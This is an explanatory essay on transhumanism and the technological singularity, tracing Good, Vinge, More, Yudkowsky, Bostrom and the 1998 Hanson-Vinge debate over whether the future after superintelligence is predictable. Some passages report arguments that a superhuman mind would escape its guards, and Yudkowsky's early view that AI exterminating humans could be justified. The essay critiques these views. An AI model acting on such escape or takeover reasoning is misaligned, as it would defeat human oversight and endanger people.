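# Transhumanism, the singularity and the unknown outcome of accelerating technology

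## What does it mean to say that nobody knows where accelerating technology leads?

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits, for instance by ending ageing or raising intelligence. Transhumanists use the word "posthuman" for a being that descends from humans or was made by them, and whose capacities far exceed those of anyone now alive. Many transhumanists also expect a singularity, a transition in which minds smarter than humans appear and transform the world. A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. It could be a computer program or a person with an altered brain.

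These expectations rest on an observation about pace. Technology changes faster than it used to, and one reason is that people use each generation of tools to make the next. Accelerationism, as the word is meant here, adds a recommendation: people should speed the process up. Someone can accept the observation and reject the recommendation. The best-known accelerationists at present belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and favours the fastest possible technological growth, AI included. (Political theorists use the same word for a family of ideas about intensifying capitalism, which is a different subject.)

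"Nobody knows where accelerating technology leads" can mean at least four different things. Admirers and critics of the technology often agree with the statement, but they may not mean the same thing by it. The writers who gave the subject its vocabulary did not all make the same claims.

### From Huxley to Kurzweil

The name "transhumanism" comes from the biologist Julian Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, which the journal *Ethics in Progress* reprinted in 2015. Huxley wrote that man was in the position of someone suddenly made managing director of the business of evolution, without being asked whether he wanted the post and without being able to refuse it. The job was to realise human possibilities as fully as possible, and Huxley thought that people had scarcely begun to explore them. He proposed education, pleasanter towns, techniques of spiritual development and a policy to check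 population growth, which are mild means by later standards. His vision did not involve superhuman machines, and he expected man to remain man while "transcending himself".

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. This is one sentence in a long obituary, and Ulam reports the topic of the conversation without quoting von Neumann directly. Both men would have known the term from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/*x* has no value at *x* = 0. An essential singularity is worse, because in any region around it, however small, the function comes arbitrarily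 close to every complex number and so approaches no single value. It is impossible to tell whether Ulam meant anything so exact.

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a mechanism. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. From there the argument is short:

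- Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
- An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer of machines than the people who built it, and could design a better machine than they did.
- That better machine could in turn design a still better one, and so on.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. The argument depends on the assumptions that a better machine can always be found and that finding it does not get harder faster than the designers get cleverer. If either assumption is false, the series can still begin, but it may slow down and stop.

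The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge turned "singularity" into the name of an expected event. Stewart Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation, traced this use to stories Vinge wrote in 1984–86. Their characters, temporarily sealed off from time, come out to find the rest of humanity gone. They work out that innovations which once took years had been arriving in months, then in days, and then the record stops. Brand took the metaphor from astrophysics. A black hole has a singularity at its centre, surrounded by an event horizon, and no light from inside that boundary reaches an observer outside.

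In *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that people could not know what the world would be like after superhuman intelligence appeared. He considered such intelligence the essence of the singularity, whereas von Neumann seemed to him to have had only ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, there would merely be a "glut of technical riches". He thought they could arise in four ways: computers that wake up, computer networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between person and machine, and biological improvement of the brain. He quoted Good's argument with approval, but was not reassured by Good's proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Such a machine, he replied, would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be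 surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Transhumanism had meanwhile become a movement. In *Transhumanism*, Andrew Pilsch (2017) credits the futurist FM-2030 with first naming it in its modern form, and describes the philosopher Max More's account as the reference point for how its members define themselves. More was the central figure among the Extropians, who took their name from "extropy", a term coined as a counterpart to entropy to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. His 1990 definition, reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), covers philosophies that seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form through science and technology. The 2003 definition from the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which More includes alongside his own, omits the word "acceleration"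 and refers instead to fundamentally improving the human condition.

More also wrote that humanists tend to rely on education and culture to improve human nature, whereas transhumanists want to apply technology to the limits that biology sets. By that test Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism", was still mostly a humanist. Huxley also thought man would remain man, but More expected people to become something that the word "human" no longer accurately describes.

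The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045 by extending trends of steady exponential growth in areas such as computing power, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans, according to the entry on the subject at LessWrong, a discussion forum much concerned with AI.

### Three schools and their strong claims

By 2007, people were using the word "singularity" for all of these ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, complained on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools and stated two claims for each: a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

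He called Kurzweil's school Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that human intuition about change is linear, so people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in the past, while technological change feeds on itself and speeds up. For example, suppose computing performance doubles every eighteen months, which is how Pilsch states Moore's law. In fifteen years it doubles ten times, from 1 to 1,024. Someone who expects the next fifteen years to add as much as the last fifteen will guess about 2,000, but if the doubling continues, the figure will be over a million. The school's strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves of this kind, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

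The core claim of Vinge's school, the Event Horizon, is that all progress so far has come from human brains, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will become strange in a way that new gadgets alone could never make it. The strong form of the claim is that one would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

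Good belongs to the Intelligence Explosion school, as did Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is Good's feedback loop, widened to include people who improve their own brains and use the gain to improve them again. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, which Yudkowsky compared to a chain of nuclear fissions. If that average is *k*, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.9, the series adds up to 10 and the process dies away. If *k* is 1.1, the sum grows without limit, and the process continues until physics stops it. On the strong claim, the steps also come at the speed of transistors, which are far faster than neurons, so the climb to superintelligence is rapid, though not necessarily smooth.

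Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support each other while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. The clearest contradiction is between the first two schools. Suppose that a forecaster extends Moore's law to 2099 to predict what computers will be able to do that year, and that smarter-than-human machines arrive in 2045. The last fifty-four years of the curve are then a forecast of how fast those machines will improve their hardware, and whether they will go on improving it at all. According to the strong claim of the Event Horizon school, no human can forecast that. If Vinge is right, the curve is worthless from 2045 on, and the forecaster can be right to trust it only if something about the later world is predictable after all.

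Both schools can be right about the years before prediction stops working. Vinge relied on this when he used the first school's method to estimate when that would happen, basing his dates on the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware.

The Intelligence Explosion is hard to reconcile with either view. Its adherents expect progress to outrun the old curve once intelligence can improve itself, so they consider the forecast for 2099 much too conservative. They also predict that intelligence will rise sharply until it meets physical limits, but prediction beyond the event horizon is supposed to be impossible.

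An old Extropian FAQ defined the singularity differently, as the inflection point of technological development, when change is fastest and about to slow. Yudkowsky's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mentions this definition only to dismiss it. The definition implies an S-shaped curve. An exponential curve has no inflection point, so anyone who dates a singularity on one has to choose a threshold. Two people can therefore both expect "the singularity" while one expects progress to slow down afterwards and the other expects it to keep accelerating.

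### Four things the phrase can claim

Brand noticed that people who took the singularity seriously treated whatever lay decades ahead as "not just unknown, but unknowable". That leaves open which aspects of that future nobody can know.

The phrase may mean that nobody can predict particular events. Meteorologists understand quite well how rain forms, but they cannot say whether it will rain in Budapest on a given afternoon three years from now. In the same sense, a person might say that nobody can tell which machines will exist in 2100 or who will control them.

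It may also mean that nobody can understand the minds involved, just as a dog cannot understand why its owner fills in a tax return. Good expected people to reach this position in stages. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that his own theory of the brain would explain part of its behaviour. But machines would design the later ones, and Good asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

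A third claim is that the process has no fixed goal, just as English has been changing for more than a thousand years with no finished form to arrive at. More wanted progress to be like this. In the principles that More and Vita-More reprint, he contrasted the static perfection of a utopia with "Extropia", his name for a society whose goals keep receding as it advances. Huxley, however, wrote that humanity would at last be fulfilling its "real destiny", so he believed in a destination, even though he thought that most of the way there was unknown.

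Finally, the phrase may mean that nobody can say whether the result would be good. The people of a town may know when a new dam will close and which fields it will flood, but not whether the town will be better off, even though they know what "better off" means. Vinge went further and doubted that people's present standards of good would still apply. Vinge thought that even if everything went as well as people could wish, the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds, and the minds of that era could merge, divide and copy parts of themselves.

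Someone can confidently predict where technology will lead without knowing whether the outcome will be good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that an explosion would "clearly occur" once a good enough machine had been set to designing a better one. Yet he left open whether it would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, which he thought would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

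People can sometimes predict whether an outcome will be good or bad without being able to predict the details. Someone who drops a lit match in a fireworks warehouse cannot predict which rocket will go off first or where it will fly, but can be quite sure that the result will be bad. Failing to understand a mind does not always prevent prediction either. A dog understands little of what its owner thinks about, but it may know when its owner will feed it. A process without a goal can also be predictable, as anyone with a map can say where a river reaches the sea.

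Whether people should hurry, slow down or wait depends mainly on how well anyone can predict what will happen and whether anyone can say that the result would be good. The idea that superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding matters mainly because it is Vinge's reason for thinking that prediction fails. The lack of a fixed goal matters because the Extropians saw it as an advantage of the process.

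## Why did Vernor Vinge call the future after superhuman intelligence unknowable, and was he right?

Vinge thought that once superhuman minds existed, people would be unable to predict even what kinds of things would happen. By contrast, people in 1993 knew that the 2030 football World Cup would end with two teams playing a final and one of them winning, even though nobody could say which team it would be.

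### From animals to the "opaque wall"

Vinge's 1993 argument begins with four routes to superhuman intelligence, and all but the biological one depend on better computer hardware. He saw having several routes as a further reason to expect superhuman intelligence, since only one had to succeed. He thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

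Vinge explained the next step, the runaway, by comparing people with animals. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because every solution is tested in the real world. If a thicker coat is harmful, the animals that have one die. People can test solutions in their heads. Someone unsure whether the ice on a lake will hold can imagine falling through it and walk round instead. This makes people thousands of times faster than natural selection at solving many problems. Machines could run such simulations much faster still, so Vinge expected a change as radical as the one from animals to humans. The new minds could then create even better ones in less time. He thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century.

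Vinge thought that his fellow science-fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". "Hard" science-fiction writers try to work out in detail what technology could do. They used to be able to place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but after their most careful extrapolations they now expected to reach it soon. Even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to posthumans.

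This trouble was real, but it is weak evidence that the future is unknowable. A forecaster may only need to know whether people will survive, not the details of daily life that a novelist has to supply.

The argument also conflates speed with depth, which Vinge separated later in the same essay. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog whose brain had been speeded up enormously and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not. Speed alone therefore does not make the future unknowable. A society of very fast humans would soon develop beyond our forecasts, but we would still recognise its members' desires, fears and quarrels. Vinge's claim has to depend on strong superhumanity, about which he admitted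 that he could argue only from analogy.

Vinge nevertheless described in some detail what might follow superhuman intelligence. He wrote that strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and that their self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. There would also be plenty of work for minds of merely human ability, some of them so one-sided that today they would end up in a mental hospital. These are guesses, but they make sense only if something about that future can be known.

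### Bostrom's three claims and the track hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson thought that people who discussed the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998, and 13 did. I. J. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to the comments, and anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September.

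In earlier conversations, Vinge had mostly met people who doubted that a machine could ever equal a human mind. He noticed that this group instead objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom began by pulling apart three claims that people made under the name "singularity":

- *Verticality*: technological progress becomes extremely fast.
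- *Superintelligence*: someone creates minds that are smarter than humans.
- *Unpredictability*: there is a point beyond which people cannot know what will happen.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether Vinge's definition included all three. If machines surpass people and technology advances rapidly, but everything then turns out much as some economist had forecast, either there was no singularity or there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered this a question about words, but thought it worth settling to avoid misunderstandings.

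He doubted that the future would be unpredictable even if the other two claims were true. He argued that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can know how present actions will affect it, so there is no reason to try to make it go well. Engineers choosing between two designs for the first superhuman machine would have no reason to prefer either one.

A belief can be discouraging and true, so this does not show that Vinge was wrong. But Vinge did not accept this implication of his claim. In the 1993 essay he compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions and so make things happen "in ways that are less inimical than others". He added that the right nudge might not be clear. But to choose a nudge that is even slightly better than chance, people must know something about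 what happens after the singularity.

Bostrom also thought people could predict some things about a superintelligence, and the computer scientist Yampolskiy quotes him at length in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He thought it would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents were competing, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Since people would build the first superintelligence, or become it, they could influence what it valued. It could then use advanced technology to make the world fit those values.

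From this last point he drew what he called the track hypothesis. Each value that the makers of superintelligence might plausibly hold defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of what they value. Once events are on the track towards one of these states, they continue until they reach it. Similarly, someone who knows that a railway line forks only once, to Leeds and to York, knows a lot about where a train's passengers will end up without knowing anything about the driver.

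Suppose a forecaster considers only two values plausible, pleasure and knowledge, and gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. She would then forecast a 70 per cent chance that a region of space will be arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom admitted that this might leave her knowing little, because it may be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and harder still to imagine what it would be like to live there. In that sense, he thought, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, even though we could usefully predict much of what they did.

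The hypothesis depends on demanding assumptions. Whoever gains control has to hold a single value, never change it, and want as much of it as possible. People seldom value things like that. Someone who loves music, for example, does not want to fill the house with pianos. If superhuman minds were similarly moderate, or if several of them bargained with each other, there could be many end states and the tracks would be of little help.

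Clemmensen (1998), another member of the mailing list, had already made a similar complaint in *Re: The Singularity* about a paper Hanson had offered, which derived mathematical predictions about behaviour after the singularity from first principles. Clemmensen called the paper well reasoned but said that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the structure and motives of the superintelligence. So one can make predictions about superhuman minds, but it is much harder to make one without assuming in advance what they want.

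### Fog instead of a wall

Hanson objected mainly to Vinge's comparison with goldfish, which suggests that no mind can understand another a few levels above it. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot understand anything abstract. Humans can, thanks to general language, and a mind with this ability can follow explanations of things it could never have invented. Thousands of students learn general relativity every year, though hardly anyone could have discovered it.

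Hanson had put the point more sharply in July, before the organised debate. He wrote in *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) that the sciences of mind already have many useful concepts, which people can use to imagine many kinds of minds and ask which of them someone would want to build. Calling superintelligence incomprehensible implies that these sciences have missed the most important concepts, and that nobody with a human brain could ever grasp them. Hanson found that hard to believe. He was replying to Damien Sullivan, who had argued from the theory of computation. Sullivan said that people who expect machines to think rely on the idea that all general-purpose computers can compute the same things, but then suppose that one of these machines will do something no such computer can.

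Hanson said that people could understand just about anything important "given enough of us and enough time", but a forecast is useful only if it is finished before the event. If a computer runs a program of a billion steps in one second, a person with a pencil who carries out one step per second, without sleeping, will need about 32 years to finish it. In principle the person can do whatever the computer does, but not fast enough to predict what it will do in the next second. Hanson has a good argument that people could come to understand a superhuman mind in outline if they had time to study it, but that is different from predicting its actions in advance.

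He thought the ability to predict "fades out into a fog of possibilities", as it always has. On this view, prediction gets harder gradually the further ahead we look, rather than becoming impossible at a certain point, and better forecasting methods can help us see further.

Hal Finney, a programmer, argued in an open discussion that the comparison with lower animals supported Hanson (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects probably do not understand anything, he wrote, but they have a working model of the world that includes people in the terms that matter to insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people trying to catch them. Fleas and cockroaches do well around people. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

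This argument is less comforting than it looks, because an animal can predict some human behaviour and still miss the behaviour that decides whether it survives. A butterfly's instincts prepare it for a grabbing hand but not for a farmer who ploughs up the meadow to plant maize, though ploughing does butterflies much more harm.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that people predict things without being certain of them. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. A future is unpredictable in Nielsen's sense only if people have no reason to think any outcome more likely than any other, and he thought it ridiculous to say this about the world after superintelligence.

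He proposed to start by ruling out some possibilities. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is a strong reason to think that nobody, however clever, can send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only elementary facts of quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits on future machines without discovering new physics.

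Computer science also limits what a superintelligence could do. Nielsen's example is a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which a short description specifies an enormous circuit of logic gates and the task is to find the circuit's output. Each extra bit in the description can double the number of gates, so 100 bits can specify about 10³⁰ of them. A machine that works through a billion billion gates per second would need about 40,000 years. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case of this problem efficiently, so a superintelligence running on ordinary computers couldn't either.

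These exclusions refute the claim that nothing can be known. They also persuaded Vinge to give up his earlier suggestion that, after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and measure success objectively. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable. But Nielsen thought that such constraints were perhaps not the interesting ones, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics, economies or societies. Knowing that no mind will send a message faster than light is useful, but we can't infer from it whether there will still be people on Earth.

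Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, was more worried about how the word "unpredictable" affected the people who used it. He complained that many discussions ended with the statement that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a religious discussion may end with "It is the Will of God". He thought this also made people feel helpless, because they saw the singularity as all-powerful and inevitable. Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans told others off for trying to analyse the post-singularity world, and he asked Vinge to tell the fans off in turn. Vinge did not quite do so, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds, and that if the transition was slow, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so".

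### Why the speed of change matters

After reading Vinge's reply, Hanson thought that he and Vinge no longer disagreed much about whether posthumans would be understandable. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would admit that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to envision. Vinge's view was radical because he expected the same degree of strangeness within a few years of the first superhuman machine.

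How far ahead people need to see depends on how fast they are moving. A driver who can see fifty metres into the fog is safe at walking pace, but at 130 kilometres per hour the car covers that distance in less than a second and a half. If superhuman minds changed the world over a century, people could revise their forecasts every year and would never need to foresee the whole change, but if the change took a month, they would have to forecast it correctly beforehand.

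Vinge defended the fast version with his comparison between natural selection, human thought and machine simulation. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when processors do, and he gave two reasons for doubt:

- Progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, while human brains went on running at the same speed.
- Computer processors had become vastly faster over the previous century, while the rate of progress had hardly increased.

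Finney replied that there might be a threshold that computers were still too weak to cross, and that their total power could overtake that of all human brains within a few decades. Hanson answered that even if computing power drove the whole economy and kept growing as fast as before, the economy would double about every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge.

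Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a calculation in which growth is a great deal faster. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and that the researchers are themselves computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and in those four years there are infinitely many doublings. At the four-year mark, the formula has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

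Hanson did not believe the assumption that the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the amount of thinking. He did not expect that doubling the number of engineers working on computer hardware next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation to illustrate feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario. He still expected a rapid take-off, for other reasons.

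Max More also expected superintelligence to change the world more gradually than Vinge did. Even a very clever machine has to wait for the results of experiments, and it needs money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. More thought the result would be a surge of progress rather than a break in history.

The infinite growth in Yudkowsky's formula also shows that calling the future a "singularity" proves little. When a formula gives an infinite answer about a physical thing, people usually conclude that the formula no longer applies. Vinge told his critics that he had liked the metaphor for this reason. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description, not that anything would become infinite. But if such a description exists, somebody might find it, and then the future would be knowable.

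### What Vinge conceded and what he kept

By the end of the debate, Vinge had reduced his position to two statements, which he repeated in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998). The first is that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and the second is that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

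This is a much weaker claim than "unknowable", because something can be less understandable than the steam engine and still be partly understandable. Hanson argued that a mind with human powers of thought can understand higher minds at least in a general way. Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against this, but his intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim.

He had also come to find a more "level-headed" picture increasingly plausible. Most human mental activity is unconscious, and conscious thought relies on it. A superhuman mind might have conscious thought no deeper than a person's, supported by an immense amount of unconscious work, so that from outside it would look like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. It would be far more capable than anyone alive, but people could imagine it quite well.

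Michael Lorrey, another participant, questioned whether the future would be unknowable to everyone. He argued that the singularity is like a horizon, which moves as the observer moves, so people who improve their own minds will see further and never reach it. Vinge agreed that it would look that way to someone who became more than human. He still preferred "singularity", because "horizon" suggests that the same person walks up to it and beyond. He compared the change to an early embryo becoming a child. The child came from the embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely moved along to better things. The answer makes no difference to people alive now who stay as they are, since what their successors can see is of no use to them.

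Vinge was not sure that the singularity would happen. In September 1998 he ranked the possibilities, putting a very sudden take-off driven by networks of many small machines first. He put no singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. To illustrate this, he had made up a law by which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so that going from a thousand units of power to a million would only double what the software could do. He did not claim that the law was true, only that sceptics in 2050 might use it to explain why nothing had happened.

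All this exasperated Hanson, and he said he gave up. He had thought that Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to support it. Now it seemed to him that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing were a separate matter he would not defend. That is a little harsh, because Vinge did give reasons, though they were mostly analogies. The debate did not change how Vinge spoke in public. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand summarised a later talk in which Vinge still considered a singularity the most likely outcome and still called what would follow it unknowable.

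### Knowing the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky, who in 1998 wanted the singularity as soon as possible, later helped develop a more exact account of what people can and cannot know about a smarter mind. Its standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they could, they could have played as well as it did. But they knew it would play to win, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. An article on Arbital, a reference site about AI and mathematics, calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. As a program becomes more intelligent, observers become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

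The Elo system, which chess players use to rate their strength, puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Between equal players *d* is 0 and *E* is 0.5, so the ratings give no hint of who will win. With a lead of 400 points, *E* is 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99. The weaker player finds it harder and harder to guess the opponent's next move, while the result becomes nearly certain.

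Vinge had reasoned this way in 1993, when he argued that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman mind. He asked readers to imagine being a prisoner whose guards thought a million times more slowly. One week for the guards would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge did not say how the prisoner would get out, but he had "little doubt" that it would, because he assumed that it wanted to escape.

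The chess forecast depends on the same kind of assumption, that the stronger player wants to win. A grandmaster playing her six-year-old nephew may want him to win. Suppose that a player with a 400-point rating lead scores 0.91 when she wants to win and, to keep the sums simple, 0.09 when she wants to lose. An observer who is 90 per cent sure that she wants to win should expect a score of 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.09, or about 0.83. An observer who has no idea what she wants should expect 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.5, the same as for two equal players. Her strength still greatly affects the result, but this second observer can't use it to predict what the result will be.

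Chess is also unusual because only the result matters. Nobody minds which pawns a program sacrifices on the way to checkmate. Outside chess, as Yampolskiy points out, there are endlessly many ways to reach any goal, and most of them have bad side effects. If a superhuman machine had the goal of ending road deaths, we could predict with some confidence that people would stop dying on the road. But the machine might achieve this with better brakes or by making it impossible for anyone to leave home, and people would care a great deal which method it used.

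Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. For a beginner, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the beginner knows that it will only make chess moves. A superhuman mind acting in the world at large would not be confined in this way, except by the limits that Nielsen was looking for. For example, even an arbitrarily clever chemist should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. But people in the tenth century could not have listed the options of people in the twentieth, whose brains were no better than theirs, and it would be rash to think that our own list is complete.

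An observer can infer some things even without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of someone finding a giant alien machine that seems very well designed. Its metal pipes and superconducting cables would suggest that its makers wanted to keep certain shapes rigid and move electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. Many different goals require the same means. Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space is a similar inference, covering what such a mind would probably gather but not what it would do with it.

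### Which versions of the claim survive

We can know some things about the world after superhuman intelligence, because physics and the theory of computation rule out some futures no matter who is in charge. Vinge never consistently believed that nothing could be known, since he described superhuman minds and hoped to influence how they came about.

The claim that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter mind will do is much stronger. Yampolskiy offers a short proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

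The proof rules out only foreseeing every decision. A mediocre chess player, for example, can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. The proof also doesn't cover people who have help, such as a second copy of the machine that they can run first. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict a superintelligence better than chance. The claim is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it already applied to Deep Blue, which did not make the world of 1997 unknowable.

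Vinge's weaker claim, that superhuman minds would make progress qualitatively less understandable, is plausible but unproven. It requires strong superhumanity, and the only evidence in the debate for such a gulf between minds was the one between people and animals. Hanson gave a reason to think that this gulf opened only once, when humans acquired general language. Nobody in the debate showed whether another exists between humans and superhuman minds.

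People most want to know whether the outcome would be good for them. If they know what a superhuman mind is trying to achieve, they can foresee part of the result, and the more capable the mind is, the more confident they can be. If they don't know its goals, greater capability raises the stakes without improving the forecast. So Vinge was right that superhuman minds could leave people unable to say what would become of them, but he was wrong to attribute this to intelligence alone, because it would also depend on how much the builders knew about what they had built. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy quotes, think that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent "by inspecting its design", or to select among consequences by selecting among designs.

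## Why did some writers want to hurry towards an outcome they could not foresee?

In *Sites*, a message to a transhumanist mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page about the singularity. The page was meant to show how incomprehensible smarter beings are and why discussing life after the singularity is futile. He also offered readers an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the singularity "as fast as possible".

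People often hurry towards things they cannot picture. A man with a burst appendix wants surgery now, even if he could not follow a description of the operation, because he trusts the surgeon and knows that waiting could kill him. Some of the writers who wanted to hurry trusted the minds that would come after us, or the process that would produce them. Others thought that the change was coming anyway, or that staying as we were was too dangerous.

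### Trust in smarter successors

In December 1996, in a thread called "Singularity-worship", Yudkowsky defended his statement that "the Powers will be ethical", the Powers being superhuman minds. He argued that most goals serve other goals. Someone might cross a room to get a tissue so that he can blow his nose and stop an itch. If he keeps asking what justifies each goal, he eventually reaches desires that evolution or his upbringing gave him without any justification. Yudkowsky thought that a mind which questioned all its goals would look for one that justified itself, and that such a goal would hold for every mind. He had not found one, so he adopted the goal of creating minds that could, and he expected those minds to reason as he did.

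By the time of the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, his argument had the following form:

- Questions of morality are questions of truth.
- Superhuman minds would be better than people at finding the answers.
- They would also be more likely to act on the answers, and better able to.
- So what they did would probably be worth far more than anything people would do, and people should create them.

This argument allows someone to recommend an outcome he knows nothing about, just as a student can copy from a much better mathematician without knowing the answers beforehand. It is also a reason to hurry, since decisions will be worse until the better minds exist. It can be used to answer any fear about the result, too. Yudkowsky wrote that if the singularity turned out to be evil, the superhuman minds would notice and stop, and that if they exterminated people, their reasons would be so compelling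 that the victims would agree if made equally intelligent. He warned his readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity.

If morality is a matter of truth, as arithmetic is, it is reasonable to expect a greater mind to know more of it. The claim that it would act on what it knew is weaker. A fraudster can know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Moral internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being moved to do it. Most people are moved at least a little, but they grew up among others who praised and blamed them, with feelings that evolution had shaped for living in groups. A machine might know the correct moral theory as it knows the population of Peru, without being moved to act on it.

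Nick Bostrom made this objection in his comment for the same debate. He called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and choose some worthy goal. He argued that such a tendency would at most be a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, although he could not imagine why anyone would build one. Bostrom was fairly relaxed about this in 1998, because he thought a superintelligence would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. But if the result depends on the values they give it, Yudkowsky's reason for haste disappears, and they should take whatever time they need to get those values right.

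Yudkowsky had seen part of the difficulty in his 1998 comment, where he considered that morality might be arbitrary and differ from one observer to another. He admitted that in that case he "could be suicidally wrong", but added that immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. He set the possibility aside because he ranked goals with a rational justification, even a hypothetical one, above arbitrary goals.

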